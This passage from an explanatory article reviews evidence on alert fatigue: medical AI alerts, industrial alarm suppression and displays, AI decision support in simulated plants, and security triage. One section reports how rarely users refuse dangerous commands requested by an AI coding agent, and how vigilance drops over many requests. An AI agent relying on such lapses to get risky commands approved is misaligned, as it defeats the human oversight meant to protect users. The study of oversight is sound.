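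An operator can't multiply severity by the score to get an expected loss, because the score is not a probability. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Showing operators each alert's true probability could let them make the calculation, provided that the hospital had checked those probabilities against its own patients.

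A correct alert is also of little use if staff already know about the problem. In the cases it caught, the new model flagged sepsis a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected it, across the four systems. By contrast, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study of the original version in two emergency departments, found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset.

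### What doctors did after an AI alert

Neither evaluation of the new Epic model measured how clinicians responded to individual alerts, which is a common gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 systematic review, found that studies deal inconsistently with who receives the alerts and whether staff can manage how many there are.

In *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied DeepCARS, a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest, at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea. A high score triggers a text message to the patient's doctor and the nurses' station. Of 29,466 patients admitted over a year, 830 met the study's criteria and had a score of at least 91.

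Doctors took action for 489 of the 830 patients (58.9 per cent) and only observed the rest. Action meant consulting a specialist, moving the patient to intensive care, or formally deciding with the patient or family to forgo life support. The patients they only observed died far less often. The odds of action were about 3.5 times as high when the score was 94 or more, so doctors also seem to have responded to the size of the score or to the signs of illness it reflected.

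The difference in deaths suggests that doctors were selecting the sicker patients rather than probability matching, even though the response rate of 59 per cent resembles matching. They may have used information such as frailty that the model doesn't have. Some of the difference arises because the definition of action includes forgoing life support, and patients who forgo it are more likely to die. Jang and colleagues worked from past records, so they can't show that the alert prompted each decision.

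The hospital was also short of staff after many junior doctors resigned, and it had cut its beds from 1,178 to 880. Even so, 830 flagged patients in a year is only about two new ones a day across the hospital. The study shows that doctors can discriminate among AI alerts when there are few of them, but it does not show how they choose when many arrive together.

A low response rate may not mean that doctors ignored the alerts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* reports that doctors upgraded antibiotics for 60 of the 659 children (9.1 per cent) who had an alert at admission. Some of the others may already have been on suitable treatment. The alerts may also have come from fixed rules rather than a learned model.

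Delaying the response to a true alert may do harm. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a study of TREWS, another machine-learning model for sepsis, that included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients. The study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so the quick responses may have occurred on better-staffed wards or for patients who were easier to diagnose.

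### Approving requests from software agents

Some AI alerts are requests for permission. A coding agent, which is software that writes and runs programs for a user, may ask the user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests from the company's own agent. Anthropic published the figure when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the requests, so it had a commercial interest in showing that human review works badly.

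A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9 per cent of commands.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether people refuse it. In a study paid for by Anthropic, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks during which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful.

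Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, so they evidently read some of its requests closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between 39 and 3 per cent doesn't measure attention alone. Users also avoid the requests altogether in a quarter of interactive sessions by starting in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

A request for permission usually holds up only the agent that sent it. A user with one agent has to decide whether to approve each command. Someone supervising several agents also has to decide which request to read first, and Anthropic's figures don't cover that situation.

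### Too many alerts, or too many false ones?

The testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The volume of requests may explain the drop, but every earlier request had presumably been harmless, so the testers also had increasing reason to expect that the next one would be. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who read quickly from the start.

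Alerts in medical records provide more direct evidence about the effect of alert volume. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* analyses alerts that advise clinicians to consider stopping a drug. Nothing indicates that a learned model produced these alerts. Each additional alert during a patient encounter cut the odds that the clinician would act on the advice by slightly more than half.

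But clinicians acted on under 1 per cent of these alerts in any case, and ignoring alerts could be a cause of their high number rather than a result, if ignored alerts appear again. Encounters with many alerts may also involve patients with more problems, which leaves less time for each alert.

Outside the laboratory, the number of alerts and the proportion that are false usually rise together. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, includes 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 found mainly negative effects. The review links ignored alarms to large numbers of false or unhelpful ones, so it can't show whether the number of alarms or their quality matters more. Security analysts' complaints about false positives also don't separate the two.

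Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of false alerts from those of alert volume. Bliss and colleagues found that people respond less when they expect fewer alarms to be true. In Stanton and colleagues' study of power station messages, the rate of arrival affected detection, but the share of important messages didn't. False alerts are therefore the better-supported explanation for people choosing not to respond, and alert volume for people failing to notice.

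Silencing repeated alerts reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the total fell substantially but the share of true alerts stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same rule, the model became worse at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They attribute the drop to early false alerts silencing later ones that would have been true.

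## Do priority labels, grouping and better displays help?

An operator facing a burst of alerts has little time to work out which ones matter, so engineers try to do part of that work beforehand. They label each alarm with a priority, hide or group alarms that follow from another alarm, and design displays that show where the trouble is. Most operators want these aids, but in simulator tests the aids have improved performance less than operators' enthusiasm would suggest. The tests described here all used conventional alarms, so they don't show how well the aids would work for alerts from learned models.

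### How an alarm gets its priority

For each alarm, engineers usually ask what will happen if nobody acts and how long the operator has to prevent it. They then use the answers to look up the alarm's priority in a grid that applies to the whole site. This grid is invented, but real ones have the same form.

| If nobody acts | More than 15 minutes to act | 5 to 15 minutes | Less than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
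| Some product goes to waste | Low | Low | Medium |
| A unit shuts down | Low | Medium | High |
| Someone could be hurt | Medium | High | High |

Two careful teams can give the same alarm different priorities if they define "time to act" differently. In the example of the failed cooling-water pump, the reactor's pressure alarm gets high priority because the pressure will become dangerous in four minutes. Suppose the compressor will shut down 12 minutes after the pump stops. The pump's motor alarm then gets medium priority if engineers count all 12 minutes. But the standby pump takes ten minutes to start, so the operator has only two minutes to spare, and engineers who subtract the response time would label the alarm high.

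EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 recommend giving about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. A high-priority label helps only if it is rare. If 5 per cent of the 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes at Milford Haven had been high priority, the two operators would have faced about 14, or one every 48 seconds. At 30 per cent, they would have faced about 83, or one every eight seconds, and would have needed some other way to choose among them. Even with the recommended split, they might have faced more than 14, because a serious upset probably sets off a higher proportion of high-priority alarms.

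Aviation classifies alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and act on it. Under US airworthiness rules for airliners, a warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and both must attract attention through at least two senses. Two warnings can still coincide, so designers also rank alerts within a class. On most airliners, for example, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over the spoken instructions of the collision-avoidance system.

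### Why a fixed label can mislead

A plant's priority label reduces severity and time to a single word. In the invented grid, "high" covers both a unit that will shut down in three minutes and a possible injury in ten. Suppose the shutdown takes two minutes to handle and the possible injury takes five. An operator who starts with the shutdown handles both in time, finishing at minutes 2 and 7. One who starts with the possible injury finishes it at minute 5, after the unit has shut down. Both alarms are correctly labelled "high", so the labels don't help the operator choose which to handle first.

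Engineers also assign the label in advance, so it fits the plant in its usual state. A low-flow alarm on one of two pumps may deserve low priority while the other pump is ready to take over, but high priority when the other is out of service for maintenance. ABS, the American ship classification society, lists incorrect priority levels among the common problems with alarm systems.

Software can correct some of these labels by checking the plant's state before it presents an alarm. Waymo's blackout marking applies a similar idea to requests from cars. Engineers must still anticipate the relevant state, and the software must have correct information about it.

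### Hiding alarms after a pump stops

Labels alone leave every alarm on the screen. After a nuclear plant shuts down unexpectedly, hundreds of alarms often arrive within several minutes, according to EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from the US electricity industry's research institute. Many of them are consequential alerts, which software can hide if it has a rule linking them to their cause. For the cooling-water pump, such a rule could work like this:

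1. The motor alarm sounds, and the software checks a second reading, such as the motor's current, to confirm that the pump has stopped.
2. The rule comes into force for four alarms that a stopped pump always causes: low pressure in the water main and low flow at the reactor, the condenser and the compressor.
3. As each of these alarms occurs, the software records it but makes no sound and keeps it off the main list.
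4. The operator sees the motor alarm, cuts the reactor's feed and starts the standby pump.
5. Two minutes after the standby pump starts, the rule lapses. Any of the four alarms that is still active then appears as a new one.

This rule hides four of the twelve alarms. A broader rule could hide all eleven consequential alerts, but that would include the reactor's high-pressure alert, which the operator has to deal with before the pump. A consequential alert is therefore safe to hide only if it needs no action of its own.

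The main danger is an independent fault that looks like a consequence of the first fault. Suppose the pipe to the reactor's cooling jacket also bursts. The low-flow alarm at the reactor now has two causes, and the rule hides it because of the pump. The operator may not learn of the burst until the standby pump has been running for two minutes, which is 12 minutes after the first alarm if starting the pump takes ten. Without the rule, the operator would have seen the low-flow alarm at once but might well have blamed the pump for it anyway, so hiding the alarm removes perhaps only a small chance of noticing the burst sooner.

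A faulty input can do more damage. If the motor reading were wrong and the software did not check it, the rule would hide real low-flow alarms while the operator looked for a fault in a working pump.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) distinguishes three ways to handle an alarm that a rule has selected. Filtering removes it. Suppression keeps it on a separate display that the operator can open. Dynamic prioritisation moves it to a visible list of less important alarms. Suppression and dynamic prioritisation both let the operator check the software's work, but suppressed alarms take effort to find, and less important alarms that stay visible can distract.

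Grouping puts several alarms under one heading, such as "Cooling water: 5 alarms", without removing any of them. The operator reads one line instead of five and opens it if necessary. A new fault can be hard to spot, because a sixth alarm may change only the number. Some systems therefore make the heading flash again whenever another alarm joins the group, a feature called reflash.

Earlier experiments disagree about whether hiding alarms helps operators find a second fault. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study reviews several of them:

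- Baker and colleagues (1985) tested seven two-person crews with a system that filtered out about half the alarms. Crews detected 81 per cent of events that came early in a scenario and 51 per cent of those that came late, and filtering did not reduce the gap.
- Fujita (1989) tested nine three-person crews with a system that coloured alarms according to whether they needed action. Crews found the original fault no faster, but found a second one faster in three of four scenarios.
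- Fink and colleagues (1992) tested 15 licensed operators. When a screen hid the alarms that normally follow a shutdown, operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a typical panel of lit tiles.

Fink's result is encouraging because hiding predictable alarms should make an independent fault stand out, if that fault has its own alarm. But the operators also switched from tiles to a screen, so hiding alarms may not explain the whole improvement. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms had helped the crew follow what was happening.

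### Three levels of reduction in a nuclear simulator

The study's own experiment, at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, separated the effects of different aids. Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in six crews of two, in a full control-room simulator based on their plant. Each crew handled 16 scenarios, such as a leaking steam generator tube or a turbine shutdown, making 96 trials in all. Experts had rated half the scenarios as simpler and half as more complex.

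The researchers varied how many alarms the software removed from the main display. At the moderate level it removed nuisance alarms, such as those from equipment that wasn't running. At the highest level it also removed redundant ones, such as a "high" alarm after a "very high" alarm for the same tank. An expert scored each crew's actions against an ideal response worked out beforehand. The scores in this table come from trials that used a mixture of tiles and lists.

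| Alarm reduction | Alarms remaining | Average task score | Operators who ranked it first | Operators who ranked it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 76 | 0 | 12 |
| Moderate | About 50% | 68 | 2 | 0 |
| Most | About 25% | 76 | 10 | 0 |

All 12 operators ranked the unreduced alarms last, but they scored about as well with them as when the number of alarms was cut to a quarter. Every crew detected and handled the faults, and an index of how well they kept the simulated plant under control did not differ significantly between alarm designs.

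The type of display mattered more in simpler scenarios than in complex ones. One display gave each of about 1,400 alarms a fixed place in a tile, spread over eight screens. A mixed display used tiles only for important alarms and put the details in message lists. In simpler scenarios, crews averaged 88 with the full set of tiles and 75 with the mixed display. In complex ones, they averaged 70 and 73. A fixed position probably helps an operator recognise a familiar pattern quickly, but that advantage may disappear when many tiles light up at once.

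The evidence for these differences is fairly weak. The researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10 per cent of the time, rather than the usual 5 per cent, and warned that some of their many tests would give spurious results. When they compared the displays with nuisance alarms suppressed, they found no effect on task scores.

### Why strong preferences came with small effects

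Operators' preferences were much clearer than their scores. Eight of the 12 liked the mixed display best, and ten preferred suppression to a visible list of less important alarms. They said that list contained little useful information and worried about reading the wrong list.

Workload ratings didn't consistently support those preferences. With the most alarm reduction, operators rated their workload at 41 under suppression and 37 with the visible list. With moderate reduction, the order reversed, with ratings of 37 under suppression and 39 with the list. Suppression was associated with better situation awareness early in a scenario but worse awareness later. Operators may have needed some of the hidden information once they began working out how the fault had developed.

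The researchers think the small effects on performance were real, and that operators changed how they searched for information to make up for a weaker alarm display. The simulator gave them many other sources, including diagrams of the plant and graphs of its measurements. Many operators said they gave up on the message list when it filled and used the tiles instead. One stopped using the alarms once he understood the fault. The alarm designs were also all good, because the researchers had followed design guidance and deliberately left out bad versions.

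This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from what operators said afterwards. They wore eye trackers in a quarter of the scenarios, but the study's performance measures don't include where they looked. If operators were compensating, scores should also have been similar at all three levels of reduction, but they were eight points lower at the moderate level than at the other two, which the researchers found puzzling. With only six crews, that difference could be due to chance.

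The researchers suggested two further tests, one with no alarm system and one with only an alarm system. If operators had compensated by using other displays, they should manage fairly well without alarms, and the differences between alarm designs should grow when alarms are all they have. A plant with fewer diagrams and graphs may therefore gain more from better alarms than this simulator did.

Operators also attached conditions to their preference for fewer alarms. One wanted the maximum reduction only if the logic was completely reliable, and several feared that it might remove something important. They had found no important alarm among those the software set aside in the 16 scenarios. That is reassuring about the faults tested, but planned scenarios provide little evidence about combinations of faults that nobody anticipated, which are where suppression is most dangerous.

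### A time line instead of a list

The nuclear study did not test a display made only of message lists, because earlier research had persuaded its researchers that lists fail when there are many alarms. Many process plants still rely on such lists. *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) compared an ordinary list with a new display that showed alarms as icons along a timeline. Twenty-four certified operators used the displays in a simulated plant. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, paid for the work.

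Operators who used the time line and focused it on one equipment area at a time responded to more process events and made fewer false responses than those who used the list. The improvement came from combining the display with this way of working, so it doesn't show the effect of the time line alone.

Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, a fuller account of the research by the same four authors, helps separate the two. It covers 45 operators from Sasol's Secunda complex in South Africa and three displays: the list, the time line and an overview arranged by equipment. The 24 operators may be among these 45, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Each operator faced six alarm floods, with an average of 110 alarms in ten minutes. About 30 of those were different alarms, and the rest were repeats.

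The researchers taught operators to use the overview to choose an equipment area, show only that area's alarms in the list, look for a pattern, record the problem, and then acknowledge the area's alarms together. On all three displays, operators who worked this way identified more underlying problems. The difference was greater with the time line than with the traditional list. But the operators chose whether to follow the method, so the better ones may have been more likely to use it.

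Despite the training, many operators went back to their old habits and treated each display as one long list. Some believed they were doing better that way because they noticed fewer alarms. They had received no feedback, so they didn't know what they had missed. Operators' preferences are therefore weaker evidence of how well a display works, since a display can feel easier to use because it leaves them unaware of problems.

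Sasol later installed the time line in a control room for three months. Half the operators on one console and all of those on the other chose to use it on normal shifts. The operators asked to keep it, and the company adopted a version on Honeywell's control system. Laberge worked for Honeywell at the time, so the firm had an interest in the outcome. The pilot shows that operators found the display worth using in real work, but Chemical Processing reports no measure of whether they handled upsets better with it.

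Adding graphics doesn't always help. In a 1989 experiment by Reising and Hartstock, which the nuclear study also reviews, 12 pilots dealt with malfunctions during simulated fighter missions. They did better with warnings, cautions and advisories written out in full than with abbreviated ones. Adding a picture showing which switch to press did not improve their performance further.

### From 250 alarms to five

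A much larger reduction in alarms produced a similar split between how operators felt and how they performed. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022) tested 11 qualified operators on a detailed simulator of an ethylene plant. It compared unimproved alarms, alarms that engineers had reviewed in advance, and "smart" alarms that also depended on the state of the plant, each with and without software that carried out much of the emergency response.

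*How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021), by Ron Besuijen and colleagues in Chemical Processing, describes the task. A refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operator had to close valves and shut off pumps while the plant burned excess gas in a flare. The operator also had to discover that one valve was still open although the screen showed it as closed, much as at Milford Haven. Smart alarms cut the alarms from about 250 to about five, and the automation cut the operator's control actions from about 120 to about eight.

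Automation reduced both workload, measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and the amount of gas flared. Smart alarms substantially reduced workload, but flaring stayed about the same. According to the journal abstract, alarm management affected both workload and performance, but that claim rests on a statistical test of the two together, which can give a significant result when only one of them changes.

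The amount of gas flared depended largely on how long the operator took to find the faulty valve, because the team held the plant's feed rate constant and measured flaring from the first alarm until the operator identified the valve. Removing 98 per cent of the alarms therefore doesn't seem to have shortened that search much. According to the magazine article, response time, workload and flaring fell by 35 to 70 per cent, but those figures combine the effects of alarms and automation.

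One likely reason is that none of the 250 alarms gave operators the information they were missing. The screen showed the wrong position for the valve, so operators had to notice that other readings didn't fit, and removing alarms doesn't make a false reading look suspicious. Automation may have helped more because it took over more than 100 actions, leaving operators time to check. The team had also told them that a valve would fail, so they had a reason to look for it whatever the alarms showed. With 11 operators, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from smart alarms.

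### Half as many alarms on a cruise ship

Plants can also reduce alarms by repairing whatever sets them off. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* describes how a researcher and the crew of a cruise ship tackled the ten most frequent alarms and cut alarms by almost 50 per cent over six months. The crew corrected valve installations, replaced faulty sensors and tuned existing systems, without new technology.

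That figure seems to be the sum of the 21 and 27 per cent calculated from the ship's past logs, not the result of a six-month test. According to Lloyd's Register, the same approach reduced alarms on a second cruise ship by 32 per cent in seven days, with further reductions in the following weeks.

These published results give alarm counts but don't measure whether officers noticed the remaining alarms sooner, dealt with them in a better order or made fewer mistakes. The ethylene experiment is a reason not to assume they did, since operators there received far fewer alarms but took about as long to find the fault.

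Repairing equipment has an advantage over suppressing its alarms, because a repair removes the fault along with the alarm. Lloyd's Register researchers warn in The Maritime Executive that removing alarms or changing their settings before fixing the equipment could mask underlying problems. Crews already run a similar risk when they silence repeating alarms without acknowledging them.

The repairs would also leave many alarms that need no action. The Maritime Executive reports that crews considered fewer than 10 per cent of alarms worth acting on. Even if a ship removed 48 of every 100 alarms and all 48 were useless, at most about 19 per cent of the rest would deserve a response. Officers would be interrupted about half as often, but they would still learn from experience that about four in five alarms need no response.

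## Does AI that filters and ranks alerts help?

Rules for hiding or grouping alarms cover only the combinations engineers anticipated. AI triage is meant to handle the rest. It uses a learned model to filter, group or rank alerts before a person sees them. The most detailed experiments on this kind of help used a simulated chemical plant. AI advice made participants faster on two fairly simple faults but brought no clear benefit in an alarm flood.

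### From raw alerts to one recommendation

Designs differ, but a complete AI triage system would work through five steps:

1. It gathers alerts from every system the operator supervises, with the measurements behind them.
2. It links the alerts that seem to have a common cause and combines them into one entry.
3. It scores each entry by how likely it is to need action and how much harm would follow from delay.
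4. It puts the entries in order, and may leave out those below a certain score.
5. It recommends an action, usually for the entry at the top.

An error usually becomes invisible at the second step. If the software wrongly links an alert to another fault, the alert loses its own line on the list. The entry that absorbed it looks complete, and the recommended action will be a sensible response to the wrong problem. An alert that is scored too low stays on the list, where an operator who reads to the bottom can find it, unless the software leaves out low scores at the fourth step. An alert that never reaches the software is also missing from the list, though the operator may still notice it on the equipment's own panel.

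A fixed suppression rule can make the same mistake, but engineers can read the rule and operators can learn which alarms it hides. A learned model may link alarms differently in two similar bursts, which makes it harder for operators to know what to check.

### An AI adviser in a formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The plant had 80 conventional alarms, including some nuisance alarms. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23 and added one form of help at a time.

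| Group | Alarm list | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

All participants went through the same three scenarios in the same order, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed, and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly and reduce the power of a pump in the meantime. In the third, a cooling fault that only a worker on site could repair caused an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the scenario ended at 18 minutes.

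The core of the AI in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) was a dynamic influence diagram, a model that connects causes, possible actions and consequences by probabilities and calculates how they develop over time. The researchers built this model largely from the plant's physical equations and gave each consequence a cost, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion.

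The software compared the readings with the model's predictions to identify a fault. It then calculated the outcomes of different actions, minute by minute, over the next ten minutes and chose the best action. If the result was a range, a second program, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), suggested an exact value. The software ignored this suggestion if it fell outside the range. In the first scenario, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program narrowed this to 5.6. The participant then saw the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of actions.

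This system diagnosed faults and recommended actions, but it did not reorder the alarm list. Groups 3 and 4 saw the same kind of list with the same colours, and the AI's only learned component suggested exact values. The experiment therefore tested AI diagnosis and recommendation, and provides little evidence about learned models that rank alerts.

### Faster at two faults, no better in the flood

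Several papers report on this experiment, but their participants overlap, so the results don't independently confirm one another. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) released the records of all 92 participants in *Experiment data*. Two other papers compare people with and without the AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 48 participants, 25 with the AI and 23 without. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same group sizes but gives the total as 47.

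Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that people with the AI reacted and responded faster in the first two scenarios but not in the third. The follow-up paper, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), analyses 87 people across the four groups and shows the pattern in more detail. The table compares group 4, which had the AI, with group 3, which had everything except the AI.

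| Measure | First fault | Second fault | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first control action | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No clear difference |
| Time to clear the pressure alarm | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Not measured |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No clear difference |
| Alarms acknowledged | Fewer with AI | No clear difference | More with AI |
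| Consequences for the plant | No clear difference | Better with AI | No clear difference |
| Share of people who failed | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The "better performance" in these papers is mostly speed. In the first two scenarios, the overall grade depended on how quickly a participant cleared the pressure alarm compared with the other participants. The AI did not significantly change how many people lost control of the plant in any scenario. But with 21 people in each of these two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

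Some of the speed probably came from the AI detecting faults early, which gave participants a chance to act before the problem set off further alarms. They also received shorter instructions and an exact value to enter. The experiment introduced all these changes at once, so it doesn't show which ones helped. An early warning without any advice might have achieved much of the same improvement.

The AI may have failed to help in the flood for several reasons. Amazu and colleagues conclude that its effectiveness may be limited in very demanding situations. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people within each group behaved so differently from one another that any benefit was hard to detect. The task may also be responsible. Nobody could repair the cooling fault from the control room, and the AI's first recommendation, to switch the cooling water to manual control and change its setting,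 did not solve the problem. People may also have been tired, because the flood always came after the training and the two other scenarios.

The coloured priorities seem to have helped more in the alarm flood than the AI did. Group 2 had a lower failure rate than group 1, whose alarms were all white, and kept the reactor under control for longer. Amazu and colleagues present the longer time as a drawback because they list it under response time. But they define the figure for this scenario as how long a participant went without a temperature spike, so longer is better.

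That finding is fragile because the 2025 paper reports 96 statistical tests, of which about five would be significant by chance alone if the groups did not really differ. The AI's effect on speed is far too strong to be due to chance, but the lower failure rate with coloured priorities and the extra acknowledgements with AI could be. Chance alone would produce differences that large about 3 and 2 times in 100, respectively.

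### Did the AI reduce workload?

In the study by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after every scenario. Frustration was clearly lower among people with the AI, but the overall score and the other five parts of the questionnaire, including mental demand and effort, did not differ significantly between people with and without it. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that the AI can reduce workload.

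The researchers also point to a lower heart rate in the AI group as a sign of less stress. They compared 14 people without the AI to 17 with it, and the difference was borderline on one statistical test and not significant on another. They used raw averages, without adjusting for each person's resting heart rate.

Abbas and colleagues report that average workload across the scenarios was lower with the AI, but in the flood alone, the AI group's workload rose and its accuracy fell. They think people could no longer follow the recommendations precisely once the situation became too complex. They propose either letting the software take over completely or letting people handle such cases manually.

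### Did people lose track of the situation?

The papers also report a drawback. The researchers measured situation awareness, or how well people understand what is happening and what will happen next. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire called SART. During the scenario, the researchers asked them questions aloud, a method called SPAM, and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

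Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in the self-ratings, but the AI group scored significantly lower on the spoken questions. Abbas and colleagues report increased situation awareness in their abstract, but their results show lower scores for the AI group on both measures.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute the lower scores to over-reliance. Working through a full procedure takes longer, but it makes people look at the process and understand it, whereas a short list of actions does not. That is plausible, but the two groups did not answer the same questions. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu and colleagues list separate wording for people with the AI:

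| Stage | Question for people without the AI | Question for people with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | Which of two alarms should you verify first, and why? | What is the AI system about? |
| Planning a response | Why has this alarm come on, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion on, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| After acting | What do you think will change now, and why? | The same question |

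The timing of the questions differed too, according to Amazu and colleagues. Most participants heard them at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, while the AI group heard them straight after particular actions. The people asking also had to know which group a participant was in.

The third question gives the fairest comparison because its wording was the same for the AI group. That group scored significantly lower on what seems to be the matching part of the results, so the AI may have left people with a weaker idea of what would happen next. The first question bears most directly on prioritising alerts, but the AI group had a different version of it, so the experiment can't show whether AI advice made people worse at judging which alarm to deal with first.

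Abbas and colleagues found that, within the AI group, people who acknowledged the AI's suggestions more often tended to score higher on the spoken questions. This appears to conflict with the over-reliance explanation, because their scores should have been lower if relying on the advice reduced awareness. But two of the three questions for this group were about the AI's suggestion, so anyone who had read it carefully was bound to do well.

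Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the AI when operators lack time for the normal procedure, and encouraging them to follow the procedure otherwise, which would limit any loss of awareness. But operators have the least time during an alarm flood, and the experiment found no measurable gain from the AI's advice in that situation.

### Who followed the advice?

People in the AI group could still use the procedures on the screen, and many preferred them. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers observed several participants who did not notice the AI's suggestion at first and some who skipped crucial steps in it. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure.

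Others tried to follow the AI's list and the procedure at once. The list was a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the state of the plant, so the two did not always match line by line. People sometimes took the differences for contradictions, became confused and stopped using the AI. The same problem could arise with ranked alerts if the AI's order differs from the coloured priorities on the same screen, because the operator would have to decide which ranking to believe before dealing with any alert.

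Abbas and colleagues used eye tracking to examine individual choices. Some people read only the AI's instructions, some combined them with the exact value it suggested, and some used only the procedures. People more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the procedures, and those with the least experience tended to follow the AI. One participant ignored the AI, failed, and still reported high trust in it, which shows that trust measured by questionnaire can differ from what people do. The researchers think this person believed the advice would have worked.

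These comparisons involve a handful of people, so they show how some operators behave, but not how common that behaviour is. If experienced operators are the least inclined to use AI advice, the people best able to notice its mistakes may be paying it the least attention.

### Can a log show that an operator is in trouble?

In the 2025 follow-up, Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict whether a participant would respond correctly, using data that a control room already records: the time to the first action, the time to the correct response, and the numbers of alarms silenced and acknowledged and of plant screens and procedures opened. They used logistic regression, adding and removing one behaviour at a time to find those that improved the prediction. They then built a Bayesian network, a model that allows for connections between the behaviours and still works when some data are missing.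 They report that some of the behaviours were useful predictors.

In the data that Abbas and colleagues analysed, people who took longer over their first action also strayed further from the AI's suggested values. Faster recovery was associated with fewer alarms and better overall performance, but the link with performance is partly built in because the performance grade was calculated from recovery time.

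The number of alarms a person acknowledges is much harder to interpret. Amazu and colleagues treat many acknowledgements as a possible sign that someone has not recognised the critical alarm. But in the flood, group 2 acknowledged more alarms than group 1 and failed less often. Group 4 acknowledged more than group 3, and their failure rates did not differ significantly. Someone who acknowledges many alarms may be dealing with them efficiently or merely silencing them, so a supervisor who watches only the count could send help to the wrong person.

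Abbas and colleagues combined process readings, alarm records and operators' actions in a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. They report that the model predicted failure in the alarm flood with 95.8 per cent accuracy, often well before it occurred. The model assigned every second of each scenario to one of three states, and they found that one state appeared only in the records of people who failed.

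The figure is not a reliable guide to accuracy in another plant, because the researchers identified the failure state by comparing it with outcomes they already knew. Reactor overheating also counted as failure, and the process records include the reactor's temperature, so part of the prediction may just be detecting that the reactor was getting hot. Such a warning can still be useful, but an ordinary temperature alarm may provide it just as well.

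### Sorting security alerts

Security operations centres have a stronger case for AI triage than most control rooms, because they receive far more alerts than any team could read. Suppose a centre receives 50,000 alerts a day, of which 5 are connected with successful attacks, about the same share as Yang, Chen and colleagues found. A hypothetical AI model discards 99 per cent of the unimportant alerts and keeps 95 per cent of the important ones. Analysts then have about 505 alerts to read, which a team might manage, though fewer than 1 in 100 of those are important. The model also discards one important alert every four days on average, but an attack often sets off several alerts, so losing one need not mean missing the attack.

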